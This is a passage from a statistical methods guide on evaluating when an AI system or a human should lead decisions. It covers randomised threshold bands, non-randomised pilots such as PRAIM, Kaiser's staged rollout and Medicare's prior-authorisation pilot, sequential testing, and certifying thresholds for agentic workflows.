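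Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from an assistant that clinicians can ignore. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, by the sample-size formula used for the randomised band and with the trial's allowance for clustering. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. The trial had 33 such events. Among the patients analysed, there were 17 in the control group and 14 in the AI group. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect in either direction.

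The raw failure rates were slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans in the AI's favour. This reversal probably arose because the split between AI and control patients differed across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 in the control group and 1,088 in the AI group. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have avoided much of this problem.

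The adjusted interval would have met a 20% margin like MASAI's. But the researchers had set no margin, and choosing one after seeing the results would make the test too easy to pass. Agweyu and colleagues rightly warn against treating the lack of a difference in rare harms as proof of equal safety.

Trials can gain precision by measuring a more common outcome, such as whether a clinician made the right decision. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, reviewers more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. Better notes may lead to better health, but a trial has to measure patients' health as well to show that.

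### Randomising only the advice

The Dane County bail experiment had no AI-led arm, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm's advice and the algorithm alone. They used 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

In their main example, the judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a new crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released without it. Because of selective labels, the records can't show how often bail was unnecessary. Randomisation avoids part of this problem. The next example uses invented results for 1,000 people in each group.

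| Result | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 160 | 165 |
| Released, no new crime | 540 | 555 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of people in every 1,000 who would commit no crime if released. The judge saw the advice in randomly chosen cases, so N is the same in both groups apart from sampling error. The judge demanded unnecessary bail from N − 540 people without the advice and N − 555 with it, so the advice prevented 15 unnecessary demands per 1,000 people, whatever N is. It also led to 5 more releases that ended in a crime, for a net reduction of 10 wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions in each group is unknown because it depends on N.

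Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. As with the loans that officers refused, the records don't show who was right when the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have released the person, so this comparison can only give a range.

Using both groups makes this range narrower. Suppose the algorithm would have released 600 of every 1,000 people. Of those 600, the judge alone released 500, of whom 95 committed a crime and 405 did not. With advice, the judge released 530, of whom 90 committed a crime and 440 did not. Because the groups are alike, at least 95 of the 600 would commit a crime if released, and at least 440 would not. The outcomes of the other 65 are unknown. In each of those cases, the algorithm could be right and the judge wrong, or the reverse, so the range for the difference between their error rates is 13 percentage points wide. Using only the judge's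 unaided decisions, it would be 20 points wide.

In the real data, the range for new crimes favoured the judge over the algorithm when an unnecessary demand for bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a crime. At lower values, the data didn't settle the question, and they didn't favour the algorithm at any value tested. The same records can test algorithms that weren't part of the experiment. When Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open-source language model, it also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge demanded it.

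They also used the ranges to look for a handover policy that would let the algorithm lead only where it would reduce errors even in the worst case the data allowed. Under the best policy they found, the algorithm led only for a small group of people with very high risk scores, for an estimated improvement of 0.4 percentage points. That is too small to justify much effort, but the method could be useful wherever the law rules out an AI-led arm.

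However, it counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released, even if bail wouldn't have prevented the crime.

### What random assignment leaves in place

As in a randomised band, chance removes confounding by anything that was true before the draw, but other problems can arise afterwards.

One problem is contamination, which occurs when people in one group get part of the other group's policy. A software error briefly gave some of the Kenyan control clinicians access to AI Consult, and clinicians at the same clinic could pass on what they had learned from it. Contamination usually makes policies look more alike. In a trial meant to show a benefit, this makes the benefit harder to detect, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help a bad policy pass. Suppose a new policy raises missed cases by 30%, and a fifth of the people in each group get the other group's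 policy. The measured rise would be only about 17%, which is inside a 20% margin. Researchers should therefore report how many people received the policy assigned to them. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 scans in the AI group, and 30 women in the control group received AI when they returned for new images. These were too few to matter much.

One group's policy can also affect the other group through workload. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and the trial cut their total reading by about 22%. They may have been less tired than usual even when reading the control group's scans. Full adoption would cut reading by about 44%, but neither group's scans were read under that lighter workload.

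Staff usually know which policy they are working under. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they couldn't choose the group but still knew which one it was. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read a scan may take more care. That extra care is part of the policy's effect if it would continue in everyday use, but it will fade if it comes from being in a trial. It is easier to keep the people who judge outcomes unaware of the groups. The Kenyan experts who decided whether treatment had failed worked from summaries that didn't identify the clinician's group.

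Novelty effects are harder to deal with in a short trial. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three months, when clinicians may still have been curious about the assistant or unsure how to use it. An organisation can compare the effect in the early and late months, but only a longer trial can show what happens after a year.

Finally, randomising within the chosen sites doesn't make them typical. One unit in Malmö read all of MASAI's scans, which came from one make of machine, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the results may not apply to less experienced radiologists and that the trial recorded no information on race or ethnicity. The Kenyan clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so AI may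 have had less room to improve care there than elsewhere.

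## Judging a field pilot that did not randomise

Many organisations pilot an AI without randomising its use. They switch it on at a few sites, or let staff decide when to use it, and compare the results with the old way of working. This comparison can be informative, but the reader has to work out what else differed between the two groups. That depends mostly on how cases ended up in each group.

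### Four common designs

A before-and-after pilot compares the same site in two periods, so its result includes the effect of anything else that changed between them. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system that alerted a British hospital's rapid response team when patients' vital signs were abnormal. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) before the system was introduced to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%) after. The alerts may have saved lives, but a milder winter could also have lowered the death rate. Organisations also tend to try something new after a bad spell. If a moderation platform usually gets 4% of posts wrong and adopts an AI after a month at 6%, the error rate will probably fall even if the AI makes no difference.

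Sites that volunteer for a pilot usually have keener staff or better equipment than the others. Suppose moderators at the volunteer offices get 96% of posts right with the AI, and those at other offices get 93% right without it. If the volunteer offices were already at 95% before the pilot, the AI probably accounts for only about 1 point of the 3-point gap.

When staff decide case by case whether to use the AI, the pilot has the same problem as past records of overrides. The AI looks better than it is if staff use it mainly on easy cases, and worse if they save it for odd ones.

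In a staged rollout, every site gets the AI eventually, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. The early sites may differ from the late ones because managers often start with the best-prepared sites or those with the most to gain. Randomising the order would solve much of this problem.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose their software

PRAIM, the German screening study behind *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, let radiologists choose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read scans from 461,818 women at 12 sites that had the system. Two radiologists read each scan. If either filed the report in the AI's viewing software, the scan went into the AI group, which had 260,739 women. The other 201,079 women were the control group.

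Radiologists led every case. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert that prompted the radiologist to look again.

During the study, the researchers learned that the AI's tags were influencing which software radiologists used. Some radiologists read all the scans tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched for practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's initial lack of a zoom function. As a result, 59% of scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group, so the control group had a higher proportion of scans likely to show cancer. The researchers had to change their analysis plan.

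PRAIM's researchers used overlap weighting. This method starts by estimating each scan's propensity score e, the probability that radiologists would use the AI on it. The researchers estimated e from the AI's tag and from which radiologists read the scan. Each scan in the AI group then gets a weight of 1 − e, and each scan in the control group gets a weight of e. The following example uses invented numbers and estimates e from the tag alone.

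| Scans | Software | Number | Cancers found | Weight | Weighted scans | Weighted cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | AI viewer | 8,000 | 8 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| Tagged normal | Usual software | 2,000 | 2 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| Not tagged | AI viewer | 4,000 | 72 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 43.2 |
| Not tagged | Usual software | 6,000 | 90 | 0.4 | 2,400 | 36 |

Weighting gives both groups the same mix of scans, and it changes the AI's apparent effect from harmful to helpful. Before weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 scans with the AI and 11.5 without it. After weighting, the rates are 11.2 with the AI and 9.4 without, so the AI appears to raise detection by 19%. This conclusion is right if only the tag influenced the choice to use the AI, because radiologists did equally well with and without the AI on the normal scans, and on the others they found 18 cancers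 per 1,000 with it instead of 15.

Inverse-probability weights would also balance the groups but, as in a randomised band, they can make a few unusual cases count for too much. If a pair of radiologists used the AI on 99% of their scans, overlap weighting gives a weight of 0.99 to each scan they read without it and 0.01 to each scan they read with it, so the pair hardly affects the result. But the estimate then applies mainly to radiologists who regularly used both kinds of software, and is a poor guide to those who almost always or almost never used the AI.

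In PRAIM, weighting changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, unweighted | Control group, unweighted | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was clearly higher with AI before weighting and slightly lower after it, and the weighted difference could be due to chance. The tags can't explain the unweighted gap in recalls, since the AI group had fewer suspicious scans. Most likely, the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women.

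PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The researchers don't yet know whether AI reduced interval cancers. MASAI, a randomised trial, also found more cancers with AI, which makes PRAIM's result more believable, although the two studies used AI differently.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the scans the AI tagged as normal had been cleared without a radiologist reading them. The AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 detected cancers and avoided 1,905 of its 11,603 recalls. Like any replay, this assumes radiologists would have read the remaining scans in the same way.

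### Kaiser Permanente's staged rollout

The US healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente introduced an automated alert at its hospitals in Northern California, and *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated it at 19 of them. Humans led every case, and every hour the software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, a nurse working remotely checked the patient's records and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital.

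The hospitals adopted the alert between August 2016 and January 2019. The three with the most expected deaths and emergencies went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of installation teams determined the order of the other 16.

The comparison group was patients who would have triggered an alert at a hospital that didn't yet have the system, including patients from the year before the first launch. Escobar and colleagues recalculated everyone's risk scores from stored records, so the same rule selected patients for both groups. Patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold in 15.8% of 15,487 hospital stays with the alert and 20.4% of 28,462 without it. Adjusted for the hospital, the general trend over time and how ill the patients were, the relative risk of death with the alert was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90).

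Adjusting for the hospital removes permanent differences between early and late sites, but not the effects of other changes that reached a hospital at about the same time as the alert. The first four hospitals provided 60% of the stays with an alert, so the early sites had a large influence on the result. In the unadjusted figures, the death rate fell by an average of about 4 points at the first nine hospitals and about 8 points at the last ten. Kaiser may have become better at running the programme, or deaths may have been falling anyway by then.

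Patients who never reached the threshold are a useful check, because the alert shouldn't have affected them much. Their relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), so a general improvement in care probably explains little of the fall in deaths among alerted patients. The check is less reassuring for intensive care admissions, which fell by 9% among alerted patients but also by 6% among those who never triggered an alert.

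Escobar and colleagues found no consistent changes in treatment that could explain the lower death rate, and couldn't rule out a broad change in hospital culture. The staged rollout is therefore fairly strong evidence that deaths fell when the programme arrived, but weaker evidence that the prediction software was responsible. Comparing patients just above and below the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford, would have been a separate test.

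### Medicare's pilot in six states

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Before certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors can ask a technology company to confirm that Medicare will pay. If they don't ask, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The companies use AI and receive a share of the money they save Medicare.

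According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the companies should approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Approvals can therefore be AI-led, but refusals are officially human-led. After a refusal, a doctor can still carry out the procedure and submit a claim. Medicare's regional claims contractor then formally denies it, and the doctor or patient can appeal. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians often defer to the AI, which would make human review a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

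CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) provides for an independent evaluation of costs and quality but doesn't describe a statistical design. According to the agency's notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS picked states whose claims contractors also serve states outside the pilot, so evaluators can compare states with the same contractor. It also favoured states with high past spending on the selected procedures. That makes savings easier to detect, but spending in states chosen because it was high may fall back even without the pilot.

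Researchers have already made a first comparison using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the pilot group. Suppose these are the average numbers of injections per state each month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot states | 800 | 650 | −150 |
| Other states | 700 | 670 | −30 |

The estimated effect is −150 − (−30) = −120 injections a month, or 15% of the pilot states' starting level. A before-and-after comparison would have given −150, and comparing the states only after the launch would have given −20. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any constant difference between the groups and any change they share. The method assumes that without the pilot, use in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

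HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes the study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by 19.5%.

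A reader can check the assumption behind such a result by looking at the trends before the launch. The midpoints of this study's two periods are 15 months apart, so if injections in the invented example's pilot states had already been falling by 5 a month relative to other states, that trend alone would account for 75 of the 120. A jump just before the launch would also be a warning sign. CMS announced the pilot about six months ahead, so some doctors may have brought procedures forward to avoid the new rules, which would exaggerate the fall.

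Another check is to look for changes in outcomes that the pilot couldn't have affected. TechTarget reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need authorisation. This makes a general fall in medical care an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out some other change that affected only the targeted procedures in those states.

### Was it the AI?

Even a perfect comparison between these states couldn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the new authorisation requirement. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, as KFF notes in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). The pilot states got the requirement, the AI and outside companies paid a share of the savings all at once, while the comparison states got none of these.

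Requiring authorisation can substantially reduce use by itself. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used Medicare's random assignment of some people to drug plans and found that requiring authorisation cut a drug's use by 26.9%. Drugs differ from spinal injections, but the pilot's reductions of 15% to 20% are well within what paperwork could achieve without AI.

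To isolate the AI's effect, Medicare would need a third group in which human reviewers handled the same kinds of requests without AI, under the same rules and payment terms. It could create this group within the pilot states by randomly assigning some requests to those reviewers.

The study also counts procedures without measuring their value to patients. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall may include procedures that patients still wanted but hadn't yet received because of delays.

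### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No check can rule out a difference that nobody recorded, but a reader can calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by k, and is present in a share p₁ of the AI group and p₀ of the comparison group. If the AI has no effect, the factor alone produces a risk ratio of

[1 + (k − 1)p₁]/[1 + (k − 1)p₀].

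In the Kaiser study, a factor that doubled the risk of death could fully explain the ratio of 0.84 if it affected 40% of the comparison patients and 18% of those with the alert. That is a large gap to remain after adjustment, especially as the two groups had almost the same average severity-of-illness score on admission.

The E-value summarises this calculation in one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the use of AI and the outcome to explain the entire result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

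R + √[R(R − 1)].

For ratios below 1, the analyst uses 1/R. The E-values are similar, about 1.67 for Kaiser and 1.63 for PRAIM, but a hidden factor of that strength is easier to imagine in PRAIM because the chance of cancer can vary many times over with how suspicious a scan looks. A feature that made cancer ten times as likely could explain the whole 17.6% increase if it were present in 8% of the AI group's scans and 5% of the control group's. Even if it were present in only 6% of the AI group's scans, the result would be close to compatible with no effect.

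PRAIM's figures show how such a difference could arise. The weighting used only two categories, normal and not normal. Among the scans not tagged as normal, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If all the cancers were among these highly suspicious scans, the AI group would have about 12% more cancers to find on scans without a normal tag. Matching the radiologists may have removed some of this difference. Hidden factors could also leave the AI group with fewer cancers to find, if radiologists preferred their usual software for the most worrying scans.

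The PRAIM researchers ran several checks for confounding. Adding age, breast density, screening round and supervision to the weighting left the increase at 17.6%. They also tested a placebo in place of the AI, which should have had no effect, and estimated a difference of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%). They concluded that no confounding remained, but the interval is wide enough to allow a bias of 10%. The placebo test also relied on their model of how radiologists chose the software, so it couldn't detect any reason for choosing it that the model left out.

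### What live use brings to light

Some of the most useful findings from a pilot don't need a comparison group. If a request system fails to open on time, nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise to know it needs fixing.

Medicare's pilot produced many findings of this kind. CMS contacted at least four of the six companies about problems in the first three months. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the letters concerned backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Lena Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, also describes delays in care and reports of harm to patients. She works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued to obtain the records and opposes the pilot's use of AI, so its selection of problems doesn't reliably show how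 common they are. But the agency's own letters are good evidence that the problems occurred.

A live pilot can also reveal a badly set threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored scans, followed by a silent run on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The AI had performed well on the stored scans, but the live cases differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

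PRAIM's radiologists used the AI in a way its designers hadn't expected, partly because their two viewing programs didn't work well together. A simulator with a single, well-designed screen would have hidden this problem. Knowing this, a screening service can fix the zoom function and make the programs compatible before it runs a randomised trial.

Live use also shows what a policy costs to run. Kaiser needed nurses to monitor alerts remotely, as well as rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. Escobar and colleagues point out that Kaiser could spread the cost of remote monitoring over 21 hospitals, and that many others may not be able to afford it. A single hospital that bought only the prediction software would be adopting a different policy from the one they evaluated.

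## Combining the designs as evidence accumulates

Each of the three designs leaves gaps that another can fill, so an organisation will usually need more than one.

| | Randomised threshold band | Simulator A/B test | Randomised field pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance assigns | Who leads each case in the band | Which policy each participant works under, or in what order | Which policy each shift, clinician or site works under |
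| Confounding removed | Anything true of a case before the draw | Differences between participants, and between cases if both parties judge the same ones | Differences between groups before the draw |
| Confounding left | All comparisons outside the band | Habits carried from one policy to the next; differences between the test and real work | Chance differences between a few large groups; people who drop out after assignment |
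| Scores covered | The band only | Any | For who should lead, only scores where the two policies differ |
| Interference captured | Only if each shift gets its own threshold | Only what the test reproduces | Most of what happens within a group |
| Rare harms | Usually too few cases | Can stage them, but can't show how often they occur | Too few cases unless the pilot is very large |
| Time and cost | Weeks or months; cheap to run | Weeks; pay for participants and expert answers | Months or years; the most expensive |

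### Matching the design to the work

A randomised threshold band works best when there are many cases, outcomes are known quickly and people can undo mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes a post, for example, the user can appeal and a moderator can restore it within days. Where mistakes are permanent, as with a missed cancer, the organisation should get as much evidence as it can from stored cases and simulators before it changes whether a human or the AI leads any live case.

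A randomised band is less useful when outcomes are slow, because the AI may have changed by the time the results arrive. A clinic can watch recalls in the meantime, but it shouldn't choose a threshold based on recalls alone, since a policy can lead to the same number of recalls and more missed cancers. Replaying old scans with known outcomes avoids the wait.

With few cases, even a quick outcome doesn't help much. For example, if a legal team checks 200 contracts a month and randomises 20% of them, the AI and the lawyers each get about 20, and telling a 6% error rate from a 4% one would take nearly eight years. It is better for the AI and the lawyers to judge the same stored contracts, because then only the contracts where exactly one of them is wrong affect the comparison. If that happens on 6% of contracts, about 1,170 contracts are enough.

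If cases compete for the same staff or beds, the organisation needs a pilot that assigns whole groups, whatever the other designs have found.

### One programme from start to finish

The moderation platform handles 10,000 posts a month, and its AI leads the 5,000 that score 0.80 or more. The platform wants to know whether it could lower that threshold. It would accept one extra error for every 25 posts taken off the moderators, so the AI can be up to 4 percentage points less accurate than they are on the posts it takes over. (The figures in this example are new.)

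The platform starts with a replay, which takes about a month. It looks up what the AI would have decided on posts where moderators took the lead, and experts grade a sample of the decisions without knowing whether the AI or a moderator made each one.

| Score | Posts a month | Moderators wrong | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–0.80 | 500 | 4% | 4.5% |
| 0.70–0.75 | 500 | 4% | 5.5% |
| 0.65–0.70 | 500 | 4% | 9% |

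Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 remain candidates, but 0.65 would cause too many errors. If the AI had been more than 4 points worse just below 0.80, the programme would have stopped at this stage.

Next, the platform spends a month testing rare failures in a simulator. Only about five posts a month between 0.70 and 0.80 contain a credible threat of violence, so experts adapt old threats until they have 600 that score in that range. The AI wrongly clears 12 of them, or 2%, with an upper 95% limit of about 3.5%. Even if moderators would have caught every threat, lowering the threshold to 0.70 would add at most about two missed threats a year, which is below the three at which the platform had decided to stop. The adapted threats may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true number could be higher.

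The simulator also has to test moderators, because users can report a post that the AI has cleared, and a moderator then reviews it. Half the moderators see the AI's verdict on a reported threat and half don't. Distinguishing a 90% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 29 moderators in each group, so the platform may have to borrow some from elsewhere. If moderators who see the verdict tend to leave threats up, the platform should hide it. If moderators miss too many threats even without seeing the verdict, the programme stops until the platform has a better way to handle reports.

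A month of silent running then tests whether a given score implies the same error rate on current posts as it did in the replay. Moderators still lead on every post scoring below 0.80, and experts grade what the AI would have done on 500 posts scoring between 0.70 and 0.80. Based on the replay, about 25 errors are expected. If the experts found more than 34, which would be unlikely by chance, the platform would stop to find out what had changed, perhaps new slang or a new group of users.

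Then comes the band. For two months, a fair coin decides who leads each post between 0.70 and 0.80.

| Score | AI-led posts wrong | Human-led posts wrong | AI's extra errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–0.80 | 22 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 0.4 points (−2.1 to 2.9) |
| 0.70–0.75 | 30 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 2.0 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |

In the upper half, the interval for the gap lies entirely below 4 points, so the platform can take a threshold of 0.75 to the next stage, but not yet 0.70. Two more months of data at the same error rates would lower the upper limit of the interval in the lower half to 3.9 points, just within what the platform will accept. If the interval in the upper half had been entirely above 4 points, the platform would have kept its old threshold.

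Finally, a three-month pilot randomly assigns each of 180 shifts to a threshold of 0.80 or 0.75, and experts grade 40 posts from each shift. With an intracluster correlation of 0.01, the interval for the difference in overall error rates is about ±1.1 percentage points. That is too wide to confirm the band's estimate, which amounts to two extra errors a month among 10,000 posts. The pilot is meant to find larger effects that the band would miss, such as moderators getting worse at the posts they still lead.

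The platform stops the trial if the error rate is clearly higher on the shifts with the new threshold, or if the moderators save no time. They would read 4,500 posts a month instead of 5,000, but the saving would disappear if the remaining posts took 11% longer on average.

### Moving the threshold and the band together

If the pilot succeeds, the platform lowers the threshold to 0.75. The band can also suggest how much further to go. In Owen and Varian's straight-line model, the point at which it starts to pay to use the AI is

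x* = (τ − 2β₂)/(2β₃).

Here x is the distance from the middle of the band, where the AI's advantage is 2β₂ (−1.2 points). The advantage grows by 2β₃ per unit of score, or 32 points in this example. The extra cost of using the AI, τ, is −4 points because the AI saves moderators' time. This gives x = −0.0875, which puts the best threshold at about 0.66.

But a threshold of 0.66 is outside the band, and in the replay the AI did 5 points worse between 0.65 and 0.70. The platform should therefore extend the band down to 0.65 before it moves the threshold that far. Assigning posts there by a fair coin would add 12 or 13 errors a month if the replay is right, so the platform might start by giving the AI only a tenth of them. It also helps to keep randomising posts between 0.70 and 0.80, so that the platform can compare the new results with the old ones. If they differ, the posts or the moderators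 have probably changed, and the platform shouldn't simply add the old data to the new.

After settling on a threshold, the platform should keep randomising a small share of the posts near it. Checking only AI-led posts might show that errors have risen, but not whether moderators would have done better on the same posts. Suppose one post in ten between 0.70 and 0.80 is led by whichever of the AI or the moderators would not usually lead it. This would add about one error a month. The moderators' workload would stay the same on average, because they would gain about 50 posts above 0.75 and lose about 50 below it. If the AI's error rate above 0.75 rose from 4.4% to 9% while the moderators' stayed at 4%, the platform would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap within about three months.

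### Why repeated looks mislead

A dashboard that updates daily makes it tempting to stop the test as soon as the result is significant. Each extra check gives random variation another chance to produce a significant result, so five checks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, as mentioned for field pilots. Five independent tests would give 23%, but each check reuses the data from earlier ones. With 100 equally spaced checks, the chance is 37.4%, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that anyone who keeps checking for long enough is certain to get a significant result, even if the two arms are identical.

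One remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look at the data. According to an article from the James Lind Library, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks at the 5% level gave nearly a 20% chance of a false alarm, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brought that chance back to 5%.

Alpha spending is a more flexible version. The analyst decides beforehand how to spread the 5% false-positive risk over the trial. With three looks, the Pocock method uses a level of about 2.2% each time. The O'Brien-Fleming method keeps most of the 5% for the end, with levels of roughly 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%. It suits a trial whose early looks are mainly for safety, because the final test is almost as powerful as it would be without them.

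The looks don't have to happen on schedule. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a researcher plans to look after a third of the data but does so only after 38%. The significance level for that look rises from 2.26% to 2.53%, and the level for the next look falls to 2.04% to compensate. But the researcher can't add a look just because the results seem promising, since that would raise the false-positive rate again.

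Always-valid methods remove that restriction. Johari and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the data under an effect of size θ by their probability under no effect. Since nobody knows the true size, they average the ratio over a range of sizes, with weights H:

Λ = ∫ [f_θ(data)/f₀(data)] dH(θ).

If there is no effect, the chance that Λ ever reaches 20 (1/0.05) is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The analyst can therefore check after every post and stop once Λ reaches 20. The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) notes that a manager can stop either when the interval excludes zero or when it is so narrow around zero that any difference is too small to matter.

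In the standard version, an anytime-valid interval is at least about 55% wider than an ordinary interval from the same data. After two months, the platform's interval for the whole band would run from −1.6 to 4.0 points instead of −0.6 to 3.0, so the platform would probably have to wait a little longer. A clinic whose safety board meets every six months will usually do better with alpha spending. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) argues that fixing the looks in advance is typically infeasible in online experiments, and this probably applies to the moderation platform too.

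### Certifying a threshold for an agentic workflow

In an agentic workflow, an AI carries out several steps of a task by itself. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a common type with two models. A generator answers the task, and a verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is below a threshold, the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The first answer to reach the threshold goes out without human review, which makes the task AI-led. If no answer reaches it, a human expert takes over.

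The verifier can give a wrong answer a high score, so Cho and Sun use expert grades to choose the threshold before deployment:

1. For each pilot task, software picks one of the candidate thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches it or the rounds run out.
2. An expert marks every answer that reached the threshold as right or wrong.
3. The analyst tests each combination of threshold and round limit to see whether its error rate is below the organisation's limit.
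4. Among the combinations that pass, the organisation adopts the one that releases the most answers.

The test calculates

p = Pr(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

where R is the number of graded answers that the combination would have released, B is how many were wrong, and α is the error limit. It is the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. Testing many combinations creates many chances to approve a bad one, so a correction called weighted Holm keeps the total risk to a chosen level. In their case study, α was 5%, the total risk was 10%, and there were 30 combinations. With those settings, 88 graded answers without a single error are enough to approve a combination that allows all ten rounds. With one error, it takes 128.

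The case study used 8,495 questions about financial reports. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the AI led an average of 2.50% of tasks, and with 5,000 it led 24.17%. These averages are misleading because they mix repetitions in which the AI led some tasks with repetitions in which it led none. With 1,000 evaluations, no combination of threshold and number of rounds passed in 27 of 30 repetitions, so humans led every task. In the other three, the method approved a threshold of 1.00 with ten rounds, which let the AI lead 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 evaluations, it approved the same combination in 29 of 30 repetitions.

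The extra evaluations provided enough evidence to use the AI, but didn't improve it. So many were needed partly because few answers scored 1.00. Judging by the release rates, about one grade in eight was for that threshold.

Three of the 250 released test answers (1.2%) were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.5%, still below the limit. Relying only on repeated high scores worked less well. When the AI released answers after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, it led 77% to 87% of the tasks but got 5.7% to 8.2% of them wrong.

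The number of evaluations needed to certify an AI depends heavily on how far its error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit and a target of 90% AI-led tasks, 600 evaluations were enough when the error rate was 5%, but 16,300 were needed when it was 9%. Halving the gap between the error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number. If an AI's error rate is only just below the limit, an organisation may find it cheaper to improve the AI than to certify it.

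The guarantee assumes that the pilot tasks are independent of each other and resemble the tasks after deployment, and that the generator, verifier and rules for running them stay the same. It also assumes that the expert's mark is correct. In the case study, the marks came mostly from a corrected answer key, and Cho and Sun left out 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine. Experts in a real organisation would have to grade such questions too.

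The method also certifies the AI against a fixed limit without comparing it with people. If experts get 1% of the same tasks wrong, an AI with a 3% error rate could pass and still be the worse leader. The organisation would need a band, or expert answers to the same tasks, to find that out.

### What carries over when the model changes

Cho and Sun's guarantee no longer holds if the generator or the verifier is replaced. An update also invalidates some of the evidence from the other designs, but usually not all of it.

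| Evidence from before the update | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Human decisions made without AI advice | Keep, if the cases and staff are similar |
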